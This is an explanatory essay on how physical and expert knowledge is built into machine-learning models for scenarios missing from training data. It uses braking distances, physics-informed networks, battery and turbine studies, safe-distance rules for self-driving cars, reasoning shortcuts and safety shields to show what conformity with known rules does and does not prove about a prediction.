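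*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) treats an unfamiliar task as a familiar one plus a change. It calls the new task reachable in one step if the change occurs in the training data. Suppose a robot has practised lifting 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilograms. A load of 7 kilograms is reachable in one step because it is 5 plus 2, and several pairs of practice loads differ by 2. A load of 12 is not, because it is at least 7 more than any practice load, and no two practice loads differ by that much. Even for 7, the prediction depends on an extra 2 kilograms having the same kind of effect above 5 as below it, which would fail if the robot's grip begins to slip at 6.

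Smoothness can also help. *Into the danger zone* (2026) considers holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their exact values on a small region determine their values further out. For these functions, it proves how quickly the error outside the training range can shrink as examples accumulate, even for large shifts. The rates depend on how far out the new cases lie, and the method needs an estimate of this distance in advance. Many quantities in physics and engineering are plausibly smooth enough, but abrupt behaviour, such as a child standing still and then running into the road, may not be.

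To rely on any of these theorems, a developer must therefore assume something about how the missing scenario relates to scenes in the data: that the same few features decide the answer, that noise enters at a certain point, or that a familiar change has its usual effect. None of the theorems shows that its assumption holds for pedestrians or tyres, and the training data may not show it either. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* proves that when noise is large enough to hide the difference between two continuations, no test within the training range can separate them. Evidence for the assumption then has to come from elsewhere, such as physics, measurements in other places, or a trial that checks predictions against withheld cases.

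## How existing knowledge is put into a model

A car's braking distance is a simple case in which physics can fill a gap in the data. Suppose a developer has measured emergency stops on a dry road, 5.1 metres from 30 km/h and 20.2 metres from 60 km/h, and needs the distance from 120 km/h, which no one has tested. A straight line through the two measurements gives about 50 metres. A ReLU network would probably give a similar distance, because its output becomes a straight line beyond the training range.

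Mechanics gives a longer distance. A car of mass *m* and speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². The tyres can resist with a force of up to *μmg*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s² and *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. Over a distance *d* this force removes energy *μmgd*. Setting the two energies equal gives

*d* = *v*²/(2*μg*),

with *v* in metres per second and the driver's reaction time left out. With *μ* = 0.7 the equation reproduces both measurements and predicts 80.9 metres from 120 km/h, 30 metres more than the line. But friction depends on the road. Wörmann and colleagues mention longer braking distances in the wet as a reason why a car must take account of the weather. If rain halves *μ* to 0.35, the car needs about 162 metres, and a developer who still uses 0.7 will predict half of that.

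### Where knowledge comes from and where it enters

Von Rueden and colleagues classify knowledge-based methods by the source of the knowledge, the form it is written in, and the stage at which it enters the learning process. They list four sources: the natural sciences, the social sciences, the experience of experts, and everyday knowledge. A surgeon's observation that larger tumours tend to come with more affected lymph nodes is expert knowledge, and the fact that birds have feathers is everyday knowledge.

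They also found eight common forms of knowledge: algebraic equations, differential equations, logic rules, simulation results, knowledge graphs (networks of concepts and their relations), probabilistic relations, invariances (changes to an input that should not affect the answer) and human feedback. The same knowledge can take several forms. The braking equation is algebraic, but a programmer could turn it into a simulator, and a driving instructor might teach it as the rule "if the road is wet, double the gap".

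Existing knowledge can enter a model at four stages: the training data, the set of candidate formulas, the learning algorithm, and the output of the finished model. Algebraic equations from the natural sciences mostly enter through the learning algorithm, and simulation results mostly through the training data. Using knowledge alongside data is older than modern machine learning, as weather forecasters have combined equations with observations since the 1950s.

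Developers can now also get everyday knowledge from large pretrained language models. A developer can ask one how rain, gravel or fallen leaves affect braking and turn the answers into rules. However, an answer counts as knowledge in von Rueden and colleagues' sense only after someone has validated it. The language model, too, learned from examples, and its answers may be least reliable for the rare situations where the developer most needs help.

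### Simulated examples

The simplest method is to compute the missing examples. The developer uses the braking equation to simulate stops from 70 to 150 km/h, adds them to the two measured stops, and trains the model as usual. The training score now depends on the model's output at 120 km/h, and a flexible enough model will predict about 81 metres at that speed. This method doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because the model may fit the simulated stops badly and those stops are only as accurate as the simulator.

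The developer could add wet roads by simulating half the stops with *μ* = 0.35. But if speed is the model's only input, the training data for 120 km/h will contain distances of 80.9 and 161.8 metres equally often, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, about 121 metres. This is 40 metres too long in the dry and 40 metres too short in the wet. The wet examples help only if the model also has an input that indicates the state of the road, such as a camera image or a rain sensor reading.

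Simulated images also look different from real ones. Von Rueden and colleagues describe programs such as SimGAN, which make synthetic images more realistic. This makes it easier for a model to apply what it learned to real scenes, but it does not correct a wrong friction value in the simulator. Developers can also give the model the simulator's result as an extra input alongside real measurements. The model can then learn how reality systematically differs from the simulation, at least in situations where both simulated results and real measurements are available.

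### A penalty for breaking known rules

Instead of adding examples, a developer can change the score that training tries to lower:

*L* = *L*_data + *λL*_knowledge.

*L*_data is the usual error against the labels, *L*_knowledge measures how far the model's outputs violate the known rule, and *λ* sets the weight of the violations. This is a *soft constraint* because the model may still break the rule if that lowers the total.

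To compute *L*_data, the developer needs a measured distance for every speed. *L*_knowledge, as von Rueden and colleagues point out, depends only on the inputs and the model's own outputs, so **a developer can compute it for inputs that have no labels**. In the braking example, the straight line fits both measurements, so *L*_data is almost zero and training on the data alone would stop there. The developer can also feed in 120 km/h and compare the model's prediction of 50.6 metres with the 80.9 metres from the equation. The squared violation is about 920, and the training program can lower it by adjusting the parameters to raise the prediction, even though nobody has measured a stop from that speed.

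The effect depends on how informative the rule is. If the developer knows only that braking distance never falls as speed rises, the straight line already satisfies the rule, so the penalty is zero and the prediction stays at 51 metres. A more informative rule is that doubling the speed quadruples the distance. The developer can penalise any difference between the prediction for 120 km/h and four times the prediction for 60 km/h. The measurement at 60 km/h keeps the prediction for that speed near 20.2 metres, so the prediction for 120 km/h moves towards 80.9 metres. This rule doesn't involve *μ*, so it would work equally well with two measurements from a wet road.

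The same mechanism gives wrong knowledge the most influence where data are missing. Suppose the developer uses the equation with *μ* = 0.7, but the only measurement is a wet-road stop of 40.5 metres from 60 km/h. With *λ* = 1, the total score at that speed is lowest at about 30 metres, halfway between the measurement and the equation's prediction. With *λ* = 9 it is lowest at about 22 metres, though more wet-road measurements would raise that figure. At 120 km/h there is no measurement to offset the equation's error, so a flexible model will settle near 80.9 metres for any positive *λ*, which is half the distance the car needs on a wet road. Developers usually tune *λ* on held-back data, but those data also lack the missing scenario.

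### Physics-informed networks and their failures

Scientists often have a differential equation for how a quantity changes but no formula for the quantity itself. During braking, for example, the car's position *s*(*t*) satisfies *s*″ = −*μg*, so its speed falls at a constant rate. A *physics-informed neural network* (PINN) takes the time *t* as input and outputs the position. The training program computes the network's second derivative at chosen times, called collocation points, and penalises the square of *s*″ + *μg*. It also penalises a wrong starting position or speed. Training requires no measurements from later in the stop.

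Training may fail to make the penalty small, so this approach does not ensure physically plausible output, although von Rueden and colleagues write that it does. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021), Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues tested PINNs on equations with known solutions. One was the convection equation, which describes a wave moving at a constant speed *β* without changing shape. At *β* = 30, the average relative error was 89.7%, and for most of the time span the network had not learned the wave at all.

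The network was large enough to represent the solution. When Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained the same network on slow waves first and then gradually raised the speed, the error at a speed of *β* = 30 fell to 2.0%. They concluded that the penalty makes the training score very hard to minimise. Changing the penalty's weight, *λ*, did not solve the problem, because a smaller weight made training easier but produced solutions that violated the equation.

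Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, give a different explanation. They found that failed networks obeyed the equation at the collocation points but violated it in between. In the braking example, such a model would obey the equation at 90, 120 and 150 km/h but not at 105. They then added a penalty on the slope of the violation, which discourages a network from obeying the equation only at isolated points. At *β* = 50, the relative error fell to about 0.0005% with 800 points in total. The best earlier method in their comparison had an error of about 0.6% with more than 10,000 points.

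This is strong evidence for overfitting in the convection equation, though Andersen and Matsubara agree that training itself is the obstacle in some harder equations. Either explanation gives developers a reason to measure violations at many points not used in training. This check also needs no labels.

All these tests took place inside the region where the collocation points lay. In *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023) instead placed points only in the first half of a time span and tested the networks on the second half. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the mean relative error was 0.3% in the first half and 53% in the second. Once a network was accurate in the first half, neither a larger network nor more points there reduced the error in the second.

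Predictions for two diffusion equations were much better, and nearly perfect in the second half. Fesser and colleagues link the difference to the mix of long and short waves in each solution. In the diffusion problems, every wave shrank in the same proportion, so the pattern kept its shape, whereas in Burgers' equation the mix changed. Even in the favourable cases, the error grew exponentially with time beyond the training span.

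Training the network first on versions of Burgers' equation with other viscosities reduced its error on the target version. The average reduction was 51% when this earlier training covered only the first half of the time span and 82% when it covered the whole span. Accuracy in the first half got worse in both cases.

A penalty therefore gives no general guarantee in a missing scenario, and it has little reliable effect where nobody computes it. The developer can compute it at more points with almost no effort, but only for speeds, times or conditions that somebody has thought of.

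### Constraints built into the model

A developer can also impose a *hard constraint* by allowing only candidate formulas that obey the rule. For braking, the model could be *d* = *cv*², with *c* as the only learned number. Fitting *c* to the two dry measurements gives a prediction of 80.9 metres at 120 km/h. The predicted distance always quadruples when the speed doubles, regardless of what the training data contain or how badly training goes.

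Such a guarantee covers only the constraint itself. If the developer builds in only the weaker rule that distance never falls as speed rises, the output at 120 km/h can be any value from the 20.2 metres at 60 km/h upwards. Many common designs contain similarly modest constraints. Convolutional networks, which are standard in image recognition, apply the same filters at every position in an image, so a filter that responds to a pedestrian on the left also responds to one on the right. Some networks that predict lake temperatures include the rule that water density can't decrease with depth, and some that predict river flow conserve the mass of water.

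A rule built into a model's structure is not always a hard constraint. Von Rueden and colleagues describe a method from the 1990s in which programmers turn logic rules into a network by assigning the parts of each rule to units and connections. The programmers then perturb the connection weights slightly and train the network on data. Training can change any of the weights, so the finished network may no longer follow the original rules.

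Mistakes in hard constraints are also harder to correct than mistakes in penalties. If the developer fixes *μ* at 0.7, the model will predict a stop of 20.2 metres from 60 km/h even after training on a thousand wet stops of 40.5 metres. With a penalty, enough measurements would outweigh the wrong value. Many constraints are also hard to build in. Krishnapriyan and colleagues note that earlier attempts to impose them exactly could require a lot of computation and did not always improve the results.

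### A network that sets the parameters of an equation

A *hybrid model* combines learned parts with parts fixed by knowledge of the process. In the version that suits braking best, a network estimates *μ* from a camera image of the road, and the equation then calculates a distance from *μ* and the speed. Von Rueden and colleagues describe similar designs for differential equations whose parameters vary in time or space in unknown ways.

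This division of labour can handle some combinations of conditions that the training data omit. Suppose the data contain stops on dry and wet roads, but only from low speeds. The network can learn from them what a wet road looks like and how much grip it offers, and the equation extends the result to 120 km/h. If the data contained no icy roads, the network would still output a value of *μ* for ice, but that value would be no more justified than any other prediction far from the training data, and any error in it would carry through the equation to the stopping distance. Even on a familiar wet road, a *μ* that is 20% too high shortens the predicted stop from 120 km/h by 27 metres.

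The developer can restrict *μ* to a plausible range, such as 0.1 to 0.9. The predicted braking distance from 120 km/h then always falls between 63 and 566 metres. This rules out absurd answers, but the range is too wide to help a driver decide when to brake.

Another kind of hybrid starts from a *physics-based model*, which computes its predictions from equations with few or no learned parts, and trains a network to predict that model's error. The final prediction is the physics-based prediction plus the predicted error. The table compares this with simpler methods for a stop from 120 km/h, using two measured stops from 30 and 60 km/h. The comparison assumes that the learned correction continues as a straight line outside the data.

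| Method | Measured dry, braking on dry road | Measured wet, braking on wet road | Measured dry, braking on wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the measurements | 51 m | 101 m | 51 m |
| Equation with *μ* = 0.7 | 81 m | 81 m | 81 m |
| Equation with *μ* = 0.7 plus learned correction | 81 m | 131 m | 81 m |
| Equation with *μ* fitted to the measurements | 81 m | 162 m | 81 m |
| **True distance** | **81 m** | **162 m** | **162 m** |

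When the measurements come from the road where the car will brake, fitting *μ* fully solves the problem of the higher speed, and the learned correction removes much of the error from the wrong *μ*. Every method fails in the last column because neither the data nor the equation contains information about the change of surface. The straight line gives the worst answer there, but relying on 81 metres would also end in a collision.

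### Checks on the finished model's output

Knowledge can also be applied after training. Von Rueden and colleagues mention discarding predictions that violate known constraints, or marking them as suspicious. Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, also list correcting a model's output as a use of knowledge at this stage. In the braking example, a short program could compute *v*²/(2*μg*) for each case and substitute that distance whenever the model predicts a shorter one. This would raise the straight line's prediction from 51 metres to 80.9.

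The check works the same way in missing scenarios as in familiar ones, and it works with any model, including one whose inner workings nobody understands. Its guarantee depends on the values used in the rule. With *μ* = 0.7, the check would accept a prediction of 81 metres on a wet road, which is too short. A cautious developer could use 0.35 everywhere, which would be safe in ordinary rain, but the car would then leave twice the necessary distance on dry roads and still too little on ice. Developers face the same choice with rules for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. If the check discards a prediction instead of correcting it, the system also needs a fallback, such as a command to slow down.

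Some checks could do harm in rare situations. Von Rueden and colleagues describe adjusting an object detector's probabilities according to whether two objects plausibly occur together. This may help to correct a detector that reports a boat in a kitchen. But it could also lower the detector's confidence when it correctly reports a horse on a motorway, because horses are rarely found there, even though the detection is urgent.

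### The methods compared on a battery

In the doctoral thesis *Addressing Low-Quality Domain Knowledge in Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, Bielski (2025) compared several of these methods for predicting the voltage of a lithium-ion cell from the current flowing through it. The training data were six recordings of the cell's response to a 10-ampere current lasting about five minutes. In one test the current flowed in the opposite direction, which the training data did not include. The physics-based model was a simple electrical circuit whose parameters Bielski set from one of the charging recordings.

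Bielski trained each network with 24 combinations of size, training length and input features, five times each. The table gives the root mean square error on the reversed current for each method's best combination, with the standard deviation over the repeats. The right-hand column includes only the six combinations in which the networks received all four available inputs, including the charge and the initial voltage.

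| Method | Best of all 24 combinations | Best of the 6 with all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on data only | 6.2 ± 2.9 | 7.3 ± 5.7 |
| Penalty | 4.6 ± 4.5 | 6.5 ± 3.4 |
| Early training on simulated voltages | 4.7 ± 1.2 | 9.0 ± 3.6 |
| Initial voltage built into the architecture | 5.6 ± 3.8 | 6.9 ± 3.5 |
| Circuit model's output as an extra input | 5.3 ± 2.9 | 7.2 ± 5.4 |
| Circuit model plus learned correction | 6.2 ± 4.5 | 6.3 ± 4.3 |
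| Circuit model alone | 15.7 | 15.7 |

The circuit model did worst by a wide margin, although it was the only method based entirely on physics. Its error was only 4.4 on the recording used to set its parameters. The failure resembles using the braking equation with a *μ* from the wrong road, except that the circuit may also have been too simple.

The differences between the other methods are small compared with their spread, and with only five runs each, a gap such as 6.2 to 4.6 could easily be chance. The order also changes between the two columns, with early training on simulated voltages going from nearly the best network to the worst. Both columns overstate how well all the networks would perform in practice, because they show the combination that did best on the reversed current itself, and a developer with no data from the missing scenario can't choose that way.

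A count over all 24 combinations is more useful to such a developer. The circuit model with a learned correction had the lowest error on the reversed current in 18 of them, so adding knowledge helped in most settings. This method was the most dependable, although it never had the lowest error in the table's left-hand column.

### When the knowledge is wrong

Even correct knowledge can be unsuitable for a task. Bielski also studied ontologies, which are catalogues of categories and the relations between them, in image classification and in predicting patients' health. Large parts of an ontology could be a poor match for the task, which significantly lowered the models' performance. People usually build ontologies for other purposes. For example, a hierarchy that groups diseases by organ may be convenient for filing records but of little use in predicting which illness a patient will develop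 next.

In another of Bielski's experiments, a wrong number in the penalty did surprisingly little damage. The networks predicted the electrical power of a small gas turbine from its control signal. The turbine's output stays constant, rises at about 6.4 watts per second, or falls at the same rate, so Bielski penalised predictions by how far their rate of change was from the nearest of these three. The penalty cut the error by 30–40%, and a network trained with it on two recordings did better than one trained without it on six. Bielski then deliberately entered false rates, and the method tolerated values up to 16 times too large or 8 times too small.

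One likely reason is that the permitted rates still included zero, which is correct whenever the output is steady. The network also had four recordings that showed the true rate. A missing scenario has no such recordings to correct a false value, so this tolerance may not extend to it.

In a PINN, the equation often has to substitute entirely for the missing data, and a wrong coefficient can do much more harm. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, trained networks to compute the flow of a fluid in a box with a sliding lid. In one version of this problem, they set a coefficient that depends on the fluid's viscosity wrong by 5–100%. The computed flows differed by 26–71% from those of networks with the correct coefficient. Part of that difference probably comes from imperfect training, since even the networks with the correct coefficient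 had large errors against a published benchmark.

The training score did not reveal which coefficients were wrong. It ranged from 0.0071 to 0.0089 with the wrong coefficients, compared with 0.0088 for the right one. McShannon and Dietrich explain that a network with a wrong coefficient is solving a different equation, and can solve it well. A low score shows at most that the network agrees with the equation its developer gave it.

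They also devised a way to recover the coefficient from a finished network without any measurements. For braking, the equation can be written as *v*² − *μ*·2*gd* = 0. An auditor would take the network's predicted distances *d* at many speeds and calculate the *μ* that makes the left-hand side as small as possible:

*μ* = Σ(*v*² · 2*gd*) / Σ(2*gd*)².

If the network's documentation gives a coefficient of 0.7 and the audit returns 0.35, a settings file probably contains a mistake. On Burgers' equation, after a typical amount of training, the audit flagged every network whose coefficient was wrong by 2% or more, and only 3 of 300 correct ones. It was less sensitive in a harder problem where the wrong value also shaped the network's architecture, and missed errors of up to 2%. Because the audit compares the network only with its documentation, it would pass a network that used the documented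 0.7 on a wet road, where that value is wrong. Finding that mistake requires measuring the road.

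## What conformity with knowledge shows about a prediction

If the knowledge is true of the situation, a prediction that violates it must contain an error, but a prediction that conforms to it can still be wrong in any way the knowledge permits. For example, a braking model that uses the friction coefficient of a dry road in the rain conforms exactly to its equation, yet predicts half the distance the car needs to stop.

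A prediction that violates existing knowledge still needs interpretation, because the error may be small. A storm forecast that breaks a known physical balance must be wrong somewhere, but it may still put the storm in the right place. The knowledge and the prediction may also be about different things. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a model by Caruana and others that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, although doctors consider asthma an added danger. The ratings were statistically accurate because hospitals treated asthmatics more intensively, while the doctors were thinking of patients who all receive the same care. Both were right, but a hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low scores would have put them in danger.

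### How much a passed check is worth

The value of a passed check depends on which errors the check can catch. Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a share *q* of its wrong predictions violate a true rule. Correct predictions never violate it. Among the predictions that conform, the share of wrong ones is then

*e*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *eq*).

If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, a rule that catches 80% of the errors leaves an error rate of 2.2% among the conforming predictions. A rule that catches only 10% of the errors leaves 9.1%, so passing that check is very little evidence that a prediction is correct.

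In a scenario missing from the training data, nobody has measured the model's error rate or the share of its errors that the rule catches. If the model is wrong half the time there and the rule catches 10% of the errors, 47% of the predictions that conform to the rule are wrong. An engineer who knew only the figures from ordinary driving might expect 2.2%.

Training a model to obey the rule also makes the check less informative, because fewer of the remaining errors violate the rule. With a hard constraint, *q* is zero and the formula reduces to *e*. The constraint may well have made the model more accurate, but a particular prediction's conformity is no further reason to trust it, since a wrong prediction would have conformed too.

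### The premises of the conformity argument

To get from conforming predictions to safe decisions in underrepresented scenarios, one needs four premises that Wörmann and colleagues leave unstated in their abstract:

1. The knowledge holds in the new scenario.
2. It excludes the errors that would be dangerous there.
3. The system applies it to the true situation and not to a misperceived one.
4. The system has a safe alternative when it rejects a prediction.

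A rule for keeping a safe distance makes a good test case, because it comes with a mathematical proof. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, as part of a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rule considers the worst case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind speeds up until it reacts, and then brakes only as hard as it has promised to. The minimum gap is

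*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*_min) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, *b*_min is the least braking it will then apply, and *b*_max is the hardest braking assumed of the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the acceleration is 3 m/s². The braking limits are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car on a dry road, and 1.5 and 3 m/s² on a slippery road.

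| | Dry road | Slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel before it brakes | 10.4 m | 10.4 m |
| Rear car's travel while braking | 57.8 m | 154.1 m |
| Front car's travel while braking | −25.0 m | −66.7 m |
| **Minimum gap** | **43.2 m** | **97.8 m** |

The proof is by induction over time. If the gap is safe at one moment and the rear car brakes as the proof assumes whenever the gap becomes too short, the rear car never hits the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves this with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. The mathematics is not in reasonable doubt, so any failure must come from the premises.

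### When the rule's numbers are wrong

If the road starts to freeze and the car keeps the dry-road gap of 43 metres, it still conforms with the rule its developers programmed, but in the worst case it hits the car ahead with a speed difference of about 42 km/h. The assumptions can also fail on a dry road. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the required gap is 48 metres, and the rear car, still 43 metres behind, hits it at about 23 km/h.

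Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than assumed, and that the limits can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. A developer could choose an extremely high braking limit for the front car, which amounts to treating every car ahead as stationary. This raises the gap in the dry-road example to 68 metres, and they argue that traffic could not flow normally with such gaps. They want regulators to set reasonable values for the limits.

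This is a good reply for foreseen conditions, but the car still has to detect which condition it is in. *Slow Down, Move Over* uses monitors that compare the cars' behaviour in a simulator with the assumptions of the proof and report any mismatch. A similar monitor on the road could warn that the tyres grip less than expected, but the warning might come only once the car was braking, when it would be too late to increase the gap.

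### Errors that the rule permits

RSS formalizes a driver's legal duty to take reasonable care. It is meant to ensure that the car never *causes* an accident, which is a weaker goal than avoiding all accidents. For example, a car passing a parked bus may assume that nobody hidden behind it will enter the road faster than a set speed. If a child runs out faster than that, the car can still hit the child even if it has followed every rule.

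Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that no rule could exclude every accident. A car in the middle lane of a motorway can't stop the cars around it from swerving into it, and the only way to avoid this risk is to stay parked. They also prove that there would be no collisions if all road users followed the rules. Both points are fair, but the proof doesn't cover a child who runs into the road, and many scenarios are missing from driving data because people rarely behave that way.

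Engineers can add rules, such as a lower speed near schools, for the dangerous errors they know about, and each new rule raises the share of errors that a check can catch. But in a scenario the training data omit, a model probably makes more errors that nobody anticipated than it does in an ordinary scenario.

### The right rule applied to the wrong scene

A car calculates its safe gap from measured positions and speeds. If its detector misses the car ahead, the safe-gap rule has nothing to apply to, so driving on conforms with it. Small measurement errors can matter too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car at 30 m/s with a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in its lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² or more. A position error of five metres, or 3.3% of the distance, could make the vehicle appear to be at the side of the road, where strong braking is unnecessary.

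They propose using three redundant subsystems, relying for example on cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light). Each subsystem decides whether a situation is dangerous, and the majority wins. If each subsystem makes each kind of dangerous mistake with a probability of at most *p*, the combined probability is at most 6*cp*², where *c* is 1 if the subsystems fail independently. With *c* = 1 and *p* = 10⁻⁵ per hour, this gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, below their target of one dangerous mistake in a billion hours. They estimate that developers could validate each subsystem with on the order of 100,000 hours of data, instead of a billion hours for the whole system.

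But if two subsystems always fail together, *c* is 100,000 and the bound rises to 6 × 10⁻⁵. Confirming directly that joint failures are rare enough would again take billions of hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue from how the sensors work, noting that bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects affect radar but not cameras. This argument is sensible for known conditions, but in a scenario missing from the training data, two sensors may fail at the same moment for unrelated reasons. For example, the camera system may not recognise an overturned lorry, while the radar software filters it out as a stationary object.

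Studies of knowledge-based methods sometimes assume that the information their rules rely on is correct. The Lamarr Institute's *Plants don't walk on the street* describes an experiment with rules such as "an object on a pedestrian path near traffic lights is a pedestrian". The rules made the labelling of distorted images more robust, but the researchers took the outlines of the objects from human annotations. They acknowledge that a real system would have to get this information from sources that are not entirely reliable.

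### Reasoning shortcuts

Checking a prediction against the rule can also miss errors in perception. *Neurosymbolic* systems combine a network that recognises concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", with a logical layer that derives a decision from them. Developers often train such a system only on the final decisions, because labelling every concept is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews *reasoning shortcuts*, in which the system reaches correct decisions that obey the rule but gets the concepts wrong.

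In their main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that outputs "red light" for both still makes the right decision every time, so neither the training score nor the rule penalizes the error. If the developers then reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may proceed whenever there is no pedestrian, the vehicle could fail to stop for a pedestrian because the network labels the pedestrian a red light.

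| Scene | Concept reported by the shortcut | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule, correct concepts | Emergency rule, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, green light | None | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Stop | **Go** |
| Pedestrian and red light | Red light | Stop | Stop | **Go** |

A system that fails to recognize a pedestrian would drive at them and still conform to a rule that it must stop for pedestrians, because the rule is applied to the system's own concept of a pedestrian. Formal verification would have the same problem. If an engineer checks whether the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian, and the verification tool uses the network's concept of a pedestrian, a positive result doesn't show that the vehicle stops for actual pedestrians.

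An arithmetic example shows how common such shortcuts can be. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learns to read handwritten digits from their sums alone, with two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Digits can be assigned to the first pair of images in ten ways and to the second in six, so sixty readings fit both sums. Only one is correct. Another reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6. A third example, 2 + 4 = 6, includes a digit from each pair and reduces the number of readings to six. Adding 4 + 4 = 8 leaves only the correct one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind, in which exchanging some concepts leaves every constraint satisfied.

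A model can also satisfy a rule by never triggering it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a rule of the form "if P, then Q" holds whenever P is false. A model that never reports a pedestrian can't violate "if there is a pedestrian, stop". The risk is greatest when labels are few and the rules provide most of the training signal, which is also when developers most want to use knowledge.

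A few concept labels can greatly improve how well a model recognises concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares new images with one labelled example of each concept. This raised the F1 score for the concepts, which penalises both misses and false alarms, from 4% to 96% on a task with even and odd digits, and from 25% to 94% on a second task. So shortcuts are solvable when the concepts look much as they do in the labelled examples. A scenario missing from the training data may contain a pedestrian who looks quite different, and the label then offers less protection.

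### Shields and safe alternatives

A *shield* is a program that checks each action a learned controller proposes and blocks those that could lead to an unsafe state. It needs a model of how actions change the situation, and it must allow for errors in perception. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates how often these errors occur from labelled data and puts a confidence interval around each estimate. Its shield tracks the states consistent with the observations so far and allows an action only if the chance of remaining safe for a set number of steps is high enough. In four case studies, this shield made the system safer than earlier methods did.

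With high probability over the training data, every action the shield admits meets the stated safety level, but this guarantee requires the true error rates to lie within the intervals. Suppose a detector missed 20 of 1,000 pedestrians in the labelled data, which gives an interval of roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. If one crossing in ten has a pedestrian and the detector reports an empty crossing, the chance that someone is there is at most about 0.3%. A shield with a limit of 1% lets the car proceed. In snow, where the detector misses half the pedestrians, the true chance is about 5%, but the shield still calculates 0.3% and lets the car proceed.

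A shield also needs a safe alternative to any action it blocks. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that, even with perfect perception, shields can lead a system into "stuck" states, in which they block every action. For example, a car may drive onto a railway crossing because each short movement forward looks safe, and then be trapped between a queue ahead and another car behind. Looking further ahead helps, but takes more computation and a model that stays accurate for longer.

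RSS handles this better than most schemes because the gap it requires leaves room to brake, which is its fallback. But braking can also be dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat "ghosts", or nonexistent dangers reported by the sensors, as a safety problem. Braking hard at high speed for no reason can cause a rear-end crash. A cautious check that rejects many predictions in unfamiliar conditions would make the car brake often in those conditions.

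### Track record or understanding

Philosophers disagree about what justifies relying on a computer's output. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, so Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend *computational reliabilism*, the view that we are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that usually produces trustworthy results. They name four sources of evidence for this reliability: verification and validation, agreement between different models, a history of successful and failed implementations, and expert knowledge. In their view, basing a simulation on well-established science may be necessary for trusting its results but is not sufficient.

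Durán later extended the view to machine learning, using the example of a drug-discovery system that drew on biomedical knowledge to suggest baricitinib, an arthritis drug, for COVID-19. Other researchers then pointed out that the drug's known mechanism could also weaken the body's defence against viruses, a particular concern for patients with weak immune systems. Further laboratory tests supported the original suggestion, but the debate was needed to establish which patients the drug was suitable for.

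When training data omit a scenario, it is hard to decide which cases a claim of reliability should cover. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) explains that, on a reliabilist view, the chance of forming a true belief from a model's output equals the model's accuracy over the relevant set of situations. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians across all driving can be fairly reliable over that set but unreliable in snow. Durán replies in part that reliability is a propensity and not merely a track record, so it includes cases that have not occurred yet. This seems right, but without a record from such cases, the evidence for the propensity has to come from elsewhere.

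In *Assessment of Predictive Uncertainty of Data-Driven Environmental Models*, Knüsel, Baumberger and colleagues (2020) look to an understanding of the process for reasons to trust a model's predictions. They reconstruct the case for trusting three learned models that project how climate change will affect selenium, an essential nutrient, in soils. The models predicted past concentrations well, but trusting them for the distant future also requires believing that the relationships they learned will persist. For that to hold, the models must represent the most important causal processes, and climate change must leave those processes unaffected.

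The models' conformity with what scientists know about selenium is one reason to believe that they represent the right processes. The other reasons include more than 30,000 soil samples from different continents and agreement between the models on the direction of change. Knüsel and colleagues treat all these reasons as inconclusive, and none supports the separate premise that the processes will stay the same. Scientists also understand selenium too poorly to judge how strong the reasons are, an uncertainty that Knüsel and colleagues call second-order. In terms of the earlier formula, nobody knows how many of the models' possible errors would have violated existing knowledge.

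O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, add that scientists have a stronger basis for trusting a model when they can attribute its successes and failures to particular components. In the braking model with a learned friction estimate, engineers know that the estimate is the part that may fail on ice, and they can test it. With a single large network that predicts the braking distance directly, they don't know which part to test, even if the network's record is just as good.

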